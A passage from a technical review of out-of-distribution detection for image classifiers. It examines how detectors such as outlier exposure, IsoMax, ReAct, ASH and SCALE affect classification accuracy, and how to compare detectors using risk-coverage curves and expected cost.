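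Generalized ODIN loses more accuracy on CIFAR-100 here than in the original paper, where its three versions lost between 1.5 and 2.2 points on a ResNet-18. The ordinary networks in the two papers are almost equally accurate, at 77.3% and 77.25%, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the difference.

Whether a small change is real depends on how much accuracy varies from run to run. If two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

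√((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

For Generalized ODIN on CIFAR-100, the standard error is 0.06 points, so chance can't explain the 2.79-point drop in accuracy. For outlier exposure, the standard error is 0.25 points, so the 0.41-point drop is less than two standard errors. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so even a difference of three standard errors could be due to chance. On ImageNet-200, the drop for outlier exposure is about four standard errors. Since outlier exposure also lowers accuracy by about half a point on all three datasets, the effect is probably real, though small.

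Zhang and colleagues trained most networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) but used official settings for methods that had them. Part of CSI's loss of nearly 16 points could therefore come from its training schedule.

A large loss of accuracy does not guarantee better detection. With CIFAR-100 as ID, MSP on the ordinary network has an AUROC of 77.8% on the easier OOD datasets, compared with 66.3% for CSI and 73.7% for ARPL. On ImageNet-200, UDG has lower accuracy than ordinary training with MSP, and a lower AUROC on both the easier and the harder OOD datasets.

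### Methods that raise accuracy

RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, is the only detector in this comparison with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy than ordinary training. Its accuracy is 95.35%, an improvement of 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.35, so the difference may well be due to chance.

On the full ImageNet, RotPred raises accuracy from 76.18% to 76.55% and LogitNorm raises it to 76.45%, all in single runs. When no official trained network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary ImageNet network for another 30 epochs. The extra epochs alone could account for a gain of this size, and giving the ordinary network 30 more epochs of ordinary training would test that.

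The evidence is better for data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images. On ImageNet-200, AugMix raises accuracy by 0.64 points and RegMixup by 0.88, and both raise MSP's AUROC a little on easy and hard OOD images. Neither was designed for detection, and neither slows the trained network. But StyleAugment, which changes the style of the training images, lowers accuracy by 2.96 points and MSP's AUROC by about two points.

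### Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning

Other results suggest that outlier exposure has little effect on classification accuracy. Macêdo and colleagues added it to a DenseNet and a ResNet on three datasets and found changes in accuracy between −0.1 and +0.3 points, all within the variation between runs. Their outlier images differed from those Zhang and colleagues used, which may be why they didn't see the half-point loss.

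Energy fine-tuning also uses outlier images, but it trains the network to give ID inputs a low energy E(x) and outliers a high one. It adds two penalties to the classification loss:

- for an ID image, the square of max(0, E(x) − m_in)
- for an outlier, the square of max(0, m_out − E(x))

An ID image is penalised if its energy is above the limit m_in, and an outlier if its energy is below m_out.

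Shah compared this with other methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, which fall into four diseases and a healthy class. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one:

| Training | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars as OOD | AUROC, flowers as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored with MSP | 93.4% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
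| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 94.2% | 75.1% | 79.4% |
| Extra "OOD" class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

According to Shah's abstract, energy fine-tuning preserves accuracy, but the results show a drop of 1.1 points, larger than for any method except WOODS. One possible reason is that Shah set m_in, the energy limit for ordinary images, at the median energy of the ordinary validation images. Half of those images therefore started above the limit, so the extra loss term was likely to change the network's response to ordinary leaves as well as to outliers. In outlier exposure, the extra term applies only to outliers.

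Shah doesn't report any variation between runs, so the loss may also be chance. The rarest class, powdery mildew, has only 237 test images but counts for a fifth of the balanced accuracy, so thirteen more mistakes on it would lower the total by 1.1 points. The gains at the top of the table may be chance too, though Shah suggests they may come from detection training acting as a mild regulariser.

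Even if the full 1.1-point loss of accuracy is real, many users would accept it here. MSP on the ordinary network does worse than chance at separating leaves from flowers, while energy fine-tuning gets 95% of the pairs right. But training with an extra "OOD" class does better on every measure in the table. Shah treats this method as an upper limit because it requires labelled OOD images from the start, but it used the same 1,600 ImageNet-O images as outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning, and the test images came from other datasets. It therefore seems worth trying whenever outlier images are available.

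### IsoMax and IsoMax+

Macêdo and colleagues designed the IsoMax loss to improve detection without slowing the network down or making it less accurate. It needs no outlier images. An ordinary output layer multiplies the features f(x) by a weight vector for each class. IsoMax instead learns a point cⱼ for each class, called a prototype, and measures how far the features are from it. If k is the correct class, the loss is

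L = −log { exp(−s‖f(x) − c_k‖) / [exp(−s‖f(x) − c₁‖) + … + exp(−s‖f(x) − c_N‖)] }

The constant s is 10 during training and 1 afterwards. Suppose there are two classes and an image lies 0.8 from the correct prototype and 1.2 from the other. With s = 10, the correct class gets 98% of the probability, so the loss is already low and would fall only slightly if the network became more confident. With s = 1, the same distances give the correct class 60%. The nearest prototype is the same in both cases, so the predicted class doesn't change. IsoMax scores an input by the entropy of its class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread.

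IsoMax+, from Macêdo and Ludermir, first scales the features and the prototypes to length one. Two such vectors can't be more than 2 apart, so the loss also multiplies every distance by one learned number, which is the same for all images and classes. The detection score no longer uses entropy. It is simply the distance to the nearest prototype, with the sign reversed so that ID inputs score higher:

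score = −minⱼ ‖f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − cⱼ/‖cⱼ‖‖

The classifier already finds this minimum to choose a class, so the score takes essentially no extra computation. On a CPU, a DenseNet with the original IsoMax took 18.0 ms per image, compared with 18.1 ms for an ordinary DenseNet.

For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The nearest prototype therefore has the highest cosine similarity, and IsoMax+ ranks inputs the same way Generalized ODIN's cosine version does with its own class vectors. But IsoMax+ has no separate divisor for each image, and the original IsoMax keeps weight decay on its prototypes. If IsoMax+ does keep its accuracy, that is further evidence that cosine similarity doesn't cause Generalized ODIN's loss of accuracy.

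Macêdo and Ludermir trained each network five times. FPR95 here is the average over three OOD datasets, and the ordinary network also uses the entropy score:

| Network and ID classes | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: IsoMax | Accuracy: IsoMax+ | FPR95: ordinary | FPR95: IsoMax | FPR95: IsoMax+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 45.7% | 15.8% | 5.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
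| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 59.5% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.9% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 56.1% |

The only loss for IsoMax+ is 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.19, so it could easily be chance. ResNet-110 gains 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, which is more than seven standard errors. So the claim that accuracy doesn't drop doesn't depend on Macêdo and Ludermir's rule of ignoring losses of up to one percent.

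The detection gains are large but uneven. On the ResNet-110 with CIFAR-100, IsoMax+ still accepts more than half of the OOD images. Two of the three OOD datasets are resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN. Zhang and colleagues leave these resized versions out of OpenOOD because resizing left visible artefacts that make the images too easy to detect.

Macêdo and Ludermir also write that IsoMax+ detects about as well as Generalized ODIN, with differences within the margin of error, but the published figures don't fully support this. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, both have an FPR95 of 22–23% on SVHN. On the resized LSUN images, IsoMax+ has 21.7% and Generalized ODIN, with its perturbation, has 6.2%. The standard deviation for IsoMax+ is 3.9 points, so this gap is far outside the margin of error. When the network is trained on CIFAR-10, IsoMax+ does better on SVHN and worse on the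 other two datasets.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the losses' designers produced it, and the accuracy results are for images of 32 × 32 pixels. OpenOOD's main results, where one might expect an independent test, include neither loss. For larger images, the accuracy claim is promising but needs testing, which is fairly easy because IsoMax+ replaces only the output layer and the loss.

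### What a network's accuracy says about detection

A more accurate classifier may not be better at detecting OOD inputs, so accuracy and detection need separate tests. Earlier studies found a link between the two, but they often compared networks with different architectures. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and the training images fixed, and tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets with each of their 56 networks.

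Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the normally trained ResNet-50, and fell slightly above that. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38 for networks less accurate than this baseline and −0.08 for more accurate ones, where 1 means the more accurate network always detects better and 0 means no tendency either way. The second correlation is so weak that accuracy is practically useless for choosing among networks above the baseline.

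Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training techniques that raise accuracy by regularising heavily, such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images. These techniques narrowed the range of the networks' largest logits, so the values for ID and OOD inputs overlapped more. The detectors ReAct and SCALE, which alter activations before scoring, got clearly worse, but KLM showed no decline.

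None of the 56 networks was trained specifically for detection, so the study doesn't measure the effects of outlier exposure or IsoMax. But its results imply that someone who retrains a classifier with a newer recipe and gains two points of accuracy may have weakened the detector, and would have to test detection again to find out.

### How to check for a drop

A fair test compares the detector's network with an ordinary one that had the same advantages:

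1. Use the same architecture, training images, augmentation, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule for both. If the detector starts from a finished classifier and trains it for 30 more epochs, give the ordinary network 30 more as well.
2. Tune the ordinary network properly. An ordinary ResNet-34 reached 78.5% on CIFAR-100 for Hsu and colleagues but 77.3% for Macêdo and colleagues, who trained it with different settings. Their IsoMax version reached 77.4%, which looks harmless next to 77.3% but would be a loss of 1.1 points next to 78.5%.
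3. If the detector needs ID images for tuning, take them out of its training set and let the ordinary network keep them. The comparison then includes the cost of giving up those images.
4. Choose the final version of each network by the same rule, such as the highest validation accuracy. Choosing one network for its detection and the other for its accuracy would exaggerate the drop.
5. Train both networks several times with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, seven runs of each give a standard error of 0.16, which is enough to notice a drop of half a point. With three runs the standard error is 0.24, and the same drop could be chance.
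6. Test both networks on the same images and count those that only one of them classifies correctly. Suppose there are 10,000 test images and the networks differ in this way on 1,000 of them, with the ordinary network right on 540 and the detector's network on 460. The drop is 0.8 points. If the two networks were really equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 points. This test covers the luck of which images are in the test set, while the repeated runs cover the luck of training.
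7. Compare the accuracy for each class. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so an overall drop of half a point means 50 more mistakes. They could be spread over all the classes, or they could be half the images in a single class, which would matter a lot if that class were a dangerous disease. But the accuracy for one class is uncertain by about 4 points with so few images, and among 100 classes a few will seem to get much worse by chance. Any class that looks bad needs a second test on new images.
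8. Measure detection on the same trained networks, and include a post-hoc detector on the ordinary one. On the easier OOD images for ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of 89.0% with outlier exposure and 90.9% with the energy score on an ordinary network. There, the half point of accuracy lost to outlier exposure bought nothing.

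## Checking for accuracy lost at test time

A post-hoc detector does not change the classifier's weights, but adding one can still reduce the number of correct answers. The detector may alter the values used to choose the label, or it may reject ID inputs that the classifier would have labeled correctly. A small code change prevents altered labels. Wrong rejections are harder to avoid, and the number of correct answers lost depends on which inputs the detector rejects.

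### Clipping large activations with ReAct

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the 2,048 features in ResNet-50's last hidden layer. ImageNet photographs produced a similar average value in nearly every feature, while OOD images tended to produce very large values in a few features, which can lead to a confident prediction. The paper's detector, also called ReAct, clips each activation at a threshold c, computes the logits from the clipped values and then usually applies the energy score.

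Suppose a network has four features. An ID input gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and an OOD input gives 2.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so both add up to 3.0. Clipping each feature at c = 1 leaves the ID total at 3.0 and lowers the OOD total to 1.4.

In a real network some ID activations also exceed c, and clipping them can change the classifier's answer. Sun and colleagues set c at a percentile of the ID activations and measured accuracy and detection at several settings. The FPR95 figures are averages over four OOD datasets:

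| Percentile | c | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 75.08% | 58.4% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 75.12% | 44.6% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 74.76% | 35.4% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 73.75% | 31.4% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 71.93% | 41.5% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 67.14% | 74.6% |

They clipped at the 90th percentile, which had the lowest FPR95 with random noise as the OOD validation set. But clipping at the 95th percentile gives 85% of the improvement with a quarter of the accuracy loss. Clipping below the 90th percentile makes both accuracy and detection worse.

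### Removing small activations with ASH

ASH removes the small activations instead of limiting the large ones. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) set the lowest p percent of an image's activations to zero. The ASH-S version then multiplies the remaining activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the activations before pruning and s₂ the sum after it. If the activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and p is 50, then s₁ is 10, s₂ is 7 and the factor is about 4.2, so the activations become 16.7, 12.5, 0 and 0. ASH finds the cut-off separately for each image, so it needs no training data.

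These are the results for ASH-S on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, again averaged over four OOD datasets:

| Activations removed | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score alone) | 76.13% | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| 90% | 74.98% | 22.8% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 64.98% | 40.5% | 88.2% |

Removing 90% of the activations lowers accuracy by 1.15 points, or about 575 more mistakes on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but it also lowers FPR95 by 36 points. Removing 99% is worse than removing 90% for both accuracy and detection, and adds roughly 5,600 mistakes compared with the unpruned network. Lighter pruning loses less accuracy, which is still 76.01% when 65% of the activations are removed. The lightest pruning with a published detection figure for ASH-S is 70%, which already lowers FPR95 to 31.6%.

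Djurisic and colleagues say that ASH preserves accuracy better than ReAct, which they report lowers it from 76.13% to 73.75%. The 73.75% figure comes from Sun and colleagues, whose network had an accuracy of 75.08% without clipping. ReAct therefore lowers accuracy by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.4, and ASH-S at 90% loses only slightly less.

### Scaling without pruning

In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that ASH works because of its scaling factor and that pruning is harmful. Their detector, SCALE, computes the same factor but applies it to every activation without pruning any.

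The four-feature example shows why the factor separates the two kinds of input. If only the largest activation counts towards s₂, the ratio s₁/s₂ is 3.0/0.9 = 3.3 for the ID input and 3.0/2.6 = 1.2 for the OOD input. Most of the OOD input's total comes from one large value, so its logits grow much less than the ID input's.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark:

| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC, harder OOD images | AUROC, easier OOD images |
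|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 76.18% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 75.58% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH-S | 75.51% | 79.6% | 96.5% |
| SCALE | 76.18% | 81.4% | 96.5% |

SCALE can change the classifier's answer, although Xu and colleagues write that it is guaranteed to keep the classifier's accuracy because multiplying all the activations by one positive number preserves the order of the logits. Each logit also includes a constant called a bias, which SCALE doesn't multiply. Suppose the activations contribute 2.0 to "dog" and 1.9 to "cat", and the biases are 0 and 0.2. The logits are 2.0 and 2.1, so the answer is "cat". If the activations grow fourfold, the logits become 8.0 and 7.8, and the answer changes to "dog". The unchanged accuracy of 76.18% suggests that such cases are rare on ResNet-50, provided that they measured this figure rather than assumed it. Multiplying the finished logits instead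 would preserve their order.

Later work has qualified the argument against pruning. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares pruning with scaling on four benchmarks and finds that, on three of them, pruning separates ID from OOD inputs better over a broad range of percentiles. It also finds that scaling fails when the last hidden layer can produce negative activations. For example, if the activations are 3, 1, −2 and −1, the total is 1 and the two largest add up to 4, so the ratio is 0.25, although it should be at least 1. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that setting negative activations to zero before computing the factor improves detection. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines activation shaping with a distance score and reports an FPR95 4.9 points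 lower than SCALE's.

### Taking the label from the unedited activations

None of these methods has to change the classifier's answers. Sun and colleagues point out that once ReAct has accepted an input, the system can classify it from the original activations. The program computes the label from the last hidden layer's unedited output and the detection score from an edited copy.

Only the last layer has to run twice. On ResNet-50, the second run takes 2 × 2,048 × 1,000 operations, or about 4 million, which is 0.05% of a forward pass. If ASH instead edited the output of the third of ResNet-50's four stages, the whole fourth stage would have to run again, which is about a fifth of a forward pass. But Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH detects best at the last hidden layer, so there is little reason to edit an earlier one.

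Finding the percentile also takes some time. Zhang and colleagues include ASH among the detectors that can slow inference by orders of magnitude, but Djurisic and colleagues describe the overhead as slight. Sorting 2,048 numbers can't explain a slowdown that large on its own, so the program is probably inefficient.

Separating the label from the score also explains why two published tables disagree. Zhang and colleagues list the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.18%, for the plain ResNet-50 and for every post-hoc detector, including ReAct and ASH. Xu and colleagues used the same benchmark and a network with the same accuracy, but found losses of 0.6 points for ReAct and 0.7 for ASH-S. OpenOOD treats a post-hoc detector as a score added to an existing classifier, so the label comes from the unedited network and its accuracy can't fall, however much the detector alters its copy of the activations.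 Xu and colleagues measure accuracy with both the label and the score taken from the edited copy.

Djurisic and colleagues prefer a single path for classification and detection to avoid a "cumbersome parallel setup". Their concern is reasonable for a device that runs a fixed program with only one set of outputs. In most other systems, a second path adds just one matrix multiplication and removes SCALE's advantage over ASH in classification accuracy, so the choice between them depends only on detection.

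Users can find out which kind of system they have by running the same ID images with the detector on and off and comparing the labels one by one, ignoring rejections. Any difference beyond rounding effects means that the label comes from the edited path. Comparing only the two accuracies could miss this, because corrections and new errors can offset each other. ReAct at the 99th percentile, for example, raised accuracy by 0.04 points, a net gain of about 20 images, but it may have corrected many more and misclassified nearly as many that were right before.

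The same check works for ODIN, which alters the image instead of the activations. Liang and colleagues classify each accepted input from the original image, so ODIN doesn't change the network's predictions. ODIN's first forward pass already produces that label, so the system only has to keep it. A program that took the label from the altered image would usually get the same answer, because the perturbation raises the score of the class the network already predicted, but a large ε could change it.

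### Correct answers that the detector rejects

Even with the right labels, a system loses a correct answer whenever the detector rejects an ID input that the classifier got right. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 ID inputs, so it gets 800 right and 200 wrong. With an acceptance rate of 95%, the detector rejects 50 of them:

| Inputs rejected | Correct answers lost | Errors caught | Correct answers left | Accuracy on the 950 accepted |
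|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 40 | 10 | 760 | 80.0% |
| Mainly errors | 10 | 40 | 790 | 83.2% |
| Only errors | 0 | 50 | 800 | 84.2% |

If the rejections are random, the system loses correct answers on 4% of all ID inputs. This is more than three times the loss from ASH at 90% pruning, and taking the label from the unedited activations does not recover these answers. Accuracy on accepted inputs stays at 80.0%, so it does not reflect the loss.

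If the classifier would have misclassified 40 of the 50 rejected inputs, only 10 correct answers are lost. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer. FPR95 and AUROC can't be used to distinguish the three cases because they depend only on the scores.

Users can measure this by counting the errors among the rejected ID inputs. With an overall error rate of 20%, random rejection would catch about 10 errors among 50 rejected inputs, give or take 3, so 13 errors would be only weak evidence that the detector does better than chance. With 10,000 test inputs and 500 rejections, random rejection would catch about 100 errors, give or take 9, so 130 would be strong evidence.

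The test inputs should also resemble those the system will receive in use. A threshold that accepts 95% of clear photographs may accept far fewer taken in fog. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet's known classes to the ID set. On the harder OOD images, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors' fell by more than 10 points. They conclude that detectors are likely to reject unusual images of known classes.

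Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 foggy photographs right, but the detector rejects 300 of the 1,000. If it rejects them at random, it discards about 180 correct answers. An average over mostly clear photographs would barely show this loss, so it is worth counting lost correct answers separately for each condition that matters.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows selective risk and coverage at every threshold, while a count describes only one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it misclassifies. To draw the curve, a program sorts the inputs by score, accepts them one at a time from the highest score down, and recalculates the selective risk after each.

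At full coverage, the system accepts all 1,000 inputs above, so the risk is 20% whatever the score. A random score keeps the risk near 20% at every coverage. A perfect score would rank all 800 correct answers first, so the risk would stay at zero up to 80% coverage and then rise. At 95% coverage, the three cases in the table have risks of 20.0%, 16.8% and 15.8%.

According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that can decline to answer, El-Yaniv and Wiener used the curve in a theoretical framework for such systems. Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied it to deep networks, with a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the risk below a set limit with high probability. Later work also summarizes the curve in a single number, the area under it (AURC), where lower is better.

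The curve can include OOD inputs too. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count every accepted OOD input as an error:

selective risk = (accepted ID errors + accepted OOD inputs) / all accepted inputs

In the earlier example with ten photographs, suppose the classifier labels four animals correctly but calls the deer in fog a horse. Three thresholds then give these results:

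| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Selective risk | Share of ID accepted | Share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 3 | none | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.88 | 5 | car | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 8 | car, bicycle, chair, deer | 50% | 100% | 80% |

The last two columns matter because papers define coverage differently. Li and colleagues use the share of ID inputs accepted. *MARVEL* (2026), which tests detectors on medical images, uses the share of all inputs accepted, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. Under that definition, even a perfect system has zero risk only up to 50% coverage, because beyond that it must accept OOD images. AURC values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

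Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked 22 detection scores by AURC and a related measure, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer with four small-image datasets as ID data. On both networks, MSP and similar probability-based scores were best at separating the classifier's correct answers from its errors. Other scores were better at detecting OOD inputs. On the convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit were strongest when the OOD images resembled the ID classes, and scores based on distances in feature space became more competitive as the resemblance weakened. The detector that catches the most OOD inputs may therefore not reject the fewest correct answers.

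For the OOD tests, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out the ID inputs that the classifier got wrong, so flagging those inputs couldn't improve a score's results. This separates OOD detection from the detection of classification errors, but it doesn't give the error rate of a complete system that must do both.

Li and colleagues measure the complete system, in which an input must pass one threshold on an OOD score and another on a confidence score such as MSP. On OpenOOD, adding an OOD score to MSP helped considerably when the OOD images were easy to tell apart from the ID classes and only marginally when they were hard. In one comparison, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CutMix was better than an ordinary network at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but worse at ranking its own errors. When both kinds of mistake were counted together, the ordinary network did better.

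The reported benefit of a second score is probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues' measures use the labelled evaluation data to pick the best pair of thresholds. Two thresholds picked this way can never do worse than one, because the search can always set one so low that it rejects nothing. A user has to choose both thresholds in advance on separate data, and the second may then turn out to be useless or harmful.

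Risk-coverage analysis can also show that a detector with an AUROC near chance has some value. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, measures how much the prediction error falls as the system rejects the inputs with the most anomalous scores. On its scale, random rejection scores 0 and an ideal ranking, which removes the largest errors first, scores 1. Every detector in this analysis had a median above 0, even though average AUROC was close to chance. The weakest averaged 0.14 and beat random rejection in 69% of the settings. Such a detector is little help in spotting OOD materials, but rejecting the inputs it ranks as most anomalous would still tend to reduce the average error of the remaining predictions.

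## Comparing detectors when their costs differ

Someone choosing a detector has to weigh missed OOD inputs against latency, memory use and classification errors. Some of these have hard limits. For example, an answer that arrives after the deadline is useless. The rest involve trade-offs, which are easier to judge in a common unit such as money. Applying the hard limits first saves work, because monetary costs then have to be estimated only for the detectors that meet them.

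### Eliminating detectors before pricing them

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set the hard limits: the deadline for an answer, the available memory and the lowest acceptable accuracy on ID inputs.
2. Discard every detector that breaks a limit.
3. Drop any detector that another one beats on every count, treating negligible differences as ties.
4. Price the rest.

Suppose a wildlife camera runs ResNet-50 on a small computer. A forward pass takes 20 ms, the answer must be ready within 50 ms, the detector can use 4 GB of memory, and accuracy must be at least 75%. The table below combines ImageNet results from Zhang and colleagues with the computation and storage counts given earlier. The LogitNorm detector normalises the logits during training and runs like an ordinary network afterwards.

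| Detector | AUROC, harder OOD images | AUROC, easier OOD images | ID accuracy | Extra computation | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 76.18% | negligible | none |
| Energy score | 75.9% | 89.5% | 76.18% | negligible | none |
| ODIN | 74.8% | 89.5% | 76.18% | 200–300% | none |
| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% | 76.18% | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% | 76.18% | 0.05% | 8.6 MB |
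| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 76.18% | about 0.05% | none |
| LogitNorm | 74.6% | 91.5% | 76.45% | negligible | none |
| Generalized ODIN | 70.8% | 85.5% | 74.85% | up to 300% | none |

Three detectors break a limit. ODIN takes too long, at least 60 ms, KNN needs too much memory, and Generalized ODIN isn't accurate enough. Generalized ODIN fails only narrowly, and with 45,000 test images its accuracy is uncertain by about 0.2 points. But ASH beats it on both detection and accuracy, so the next step would eliminate it anyway.

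The third step leaves ASH and LogitNorm. ASH beats ViM outright. It also detects better than MSP and the energy score at the same accuracy, and its 0.05% of extra computation adds a negligible hundredth of a millisecond here. This step would have eliminated ODIN even without a deadline, because the energy score matches it on the easier images and beats it by 1.1 points on the harder ones, with no extra passes.

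These eliminations apply only to this network and these images. On CIFAR-10, ASH has an AUROC of 75.3% on the harder images and 78.5% on the easier ones, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for MSP, so MSP would eliminate ASH there. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that performs best on every dataset. Users should therefore fill in the table with their own measurements where they can.

A published table can support this procedure only if it has enough columns. For each detector, it should give:

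- FPR95 and AUROC for each OOD dataset, with the share of OOD inputs in the test
- accuracy on ID inputs, next to that of an ordinary network with the same training, and the variation between runs
- the share of ID inputs that the system accepts but misclassifies
- end-to-end time for single inputs and for larger batches, including the slowest cases
- the number of forward and backward passes
- peak memory and stored data
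- any special training, and the images used for tuning.

### Expected cost per input

For the detectors that remain, a single formula adds up the costs:

expected cost = π · FPR · m + (1 − π) · (r · R + e · E) + c

Here π is the share of inputs that are OOD, and m is the cost of accepting one of them. The detector rejects a share r of ID inputs, at a cost of R each, perhaps because a person then has to review the image. It accepts another share e, which the classifier gets wrong, at a cost of E each. The last term, c, is the computing cost per input. If a person also reviews every rejected OOD input, m should be the harm from accepting an OOD input minus the cost of that review.

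In an invented example, 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector accepts 40% of them, each of which costs $5. It rejects 5% of ID inputs, at $0.10 each, and accepts another 4% that the classifier mislabels, at $0.50 each. Averaged over all inputs, accepted OOD inputs cost 2.0 cents per input, rejected ID inputs 0.5 cents and mislabelled ID inputs 2.0 cents. ODIN's extra passes would add only 0.003 cents per input, even on the slow CPU priced earlier.

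Suppose a training-based detector lowers FPR by 10 points but raises e by one point. Per input, it saves 0.01 × 0.10 × m = 0.001m and adds a cost of 0.99 × 0.01 × E = 0.0099E, so it is worth using only if m is more than 9.9 times E. In the example, m is ten times E, so the detector saves $0.00500 per input and adds $0.00495, almost breaking even.

If only computation rises, by Δc per input, the same 10-point fall in FPR saves money when m is more than 1,000 times Δc. In the earlier example, ODIN added up to $0.34 per million images with large batches, so an accepted OOD input would have to cost more than 0.034 cents. On the slow CPU, ODIN added $33.67 per million, which raises the threshold to 3.4 cents. Both thresholds are small, so a deadline or unsuitable hardware is more likely to rule out ODIN than the cost of computation. But the calculation assumes that FPR falls. Where ODIN detects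 worse than MSP, as it often did on clean images, no value of m justifies the extra passes.

### How the share of OOD inputs changes the choice

In general, the two conditions are m > [(1 − π)/π] · (Δe/ΔFPR) · E for an accuracy loss and m > Δc/(π · ΔFPR) for extra computation. With FPR again falling by 10 points, they give:

| OOD share π | If e rises by one point, m must exceed | If only computation rises, m must exceed |
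|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 E | 10,000 Δc |
| 1% | 9.9 E | 1,000 Δc |
| 10% | 0.9 E | 100 Δc |
| 50% | 0.1 E | 20 Δc |

If accepting an OOD input is 20 times as bad as a wrong label, the less accurate system is the better choice only when more than about 0.5% of inputs are OOD.

The same calculation applies to the choice between ASH and LogitNorm. LogitNorm is 0.27 points more accurate, so if ASH's FPR is 10 points lower and 1% of inputs are OOD, ASH is better when m exceeds about 2.7E. If LogitNorm's accuracy advantage came only from its extra training, ASH would be better whatever the values of m and E. AUROC can't replace FPR in this calculation because the cost depends on the threshold in use.

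The difficulty is that users seldom know π. *SCOD* (2024), a theoretical treatment of classifiers that reject both OOD inputs and likely errors, avoids the need for it. The user sets a minimum acceptance rate, and the system then minimises

(1 − α) · selective risk + α · FPR

where selective risk covers only ID inputs and α is the relative cost of accepting OOD inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also lets the user set a cost for failing to reject an OOD input.

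However, choosing α still implies a guess about π. With α = 0.5, one point of FPR counts as much as one point of selective risk. At an acceptance rate of 95%, this weighting matches the expected cost only if m is 94 times E when 1% of inputs are OOD, or 8.6 times E when 10% are. It may be clearer to calculate the expected cost for several plausible values of π and see whether the preferred detector changes.

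For some detectors, FPR depends on π. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, DART's FPR95 was 14.3% when half of each batch was OOD and 68.6% when a tenth was. Even with the balanced start and slower updates described earlier, it was 30.2% when 1% of inputs were OOD, which is the value to use in the formula for a stream like that.

The error share e also depends on conditions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy only slightly in OpenOOD's tests on clean images. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions. If a camera often works in fog, a value of e measured on clear photographs will greatly understate the accuracy lost to outlier exposure.

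### Detectors that also catch errors

A detector can reduce e without changing the classifier, by rejecting inputs the classifier would get wrong. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy, random rejection of 5% of ID inputs left e at 19%, while rejecting mainly errors lowered it to 16%. If 1% of inputs are OOD and m is ten times E, this three-point difference is worth as much as a 30-point fall in FPR.

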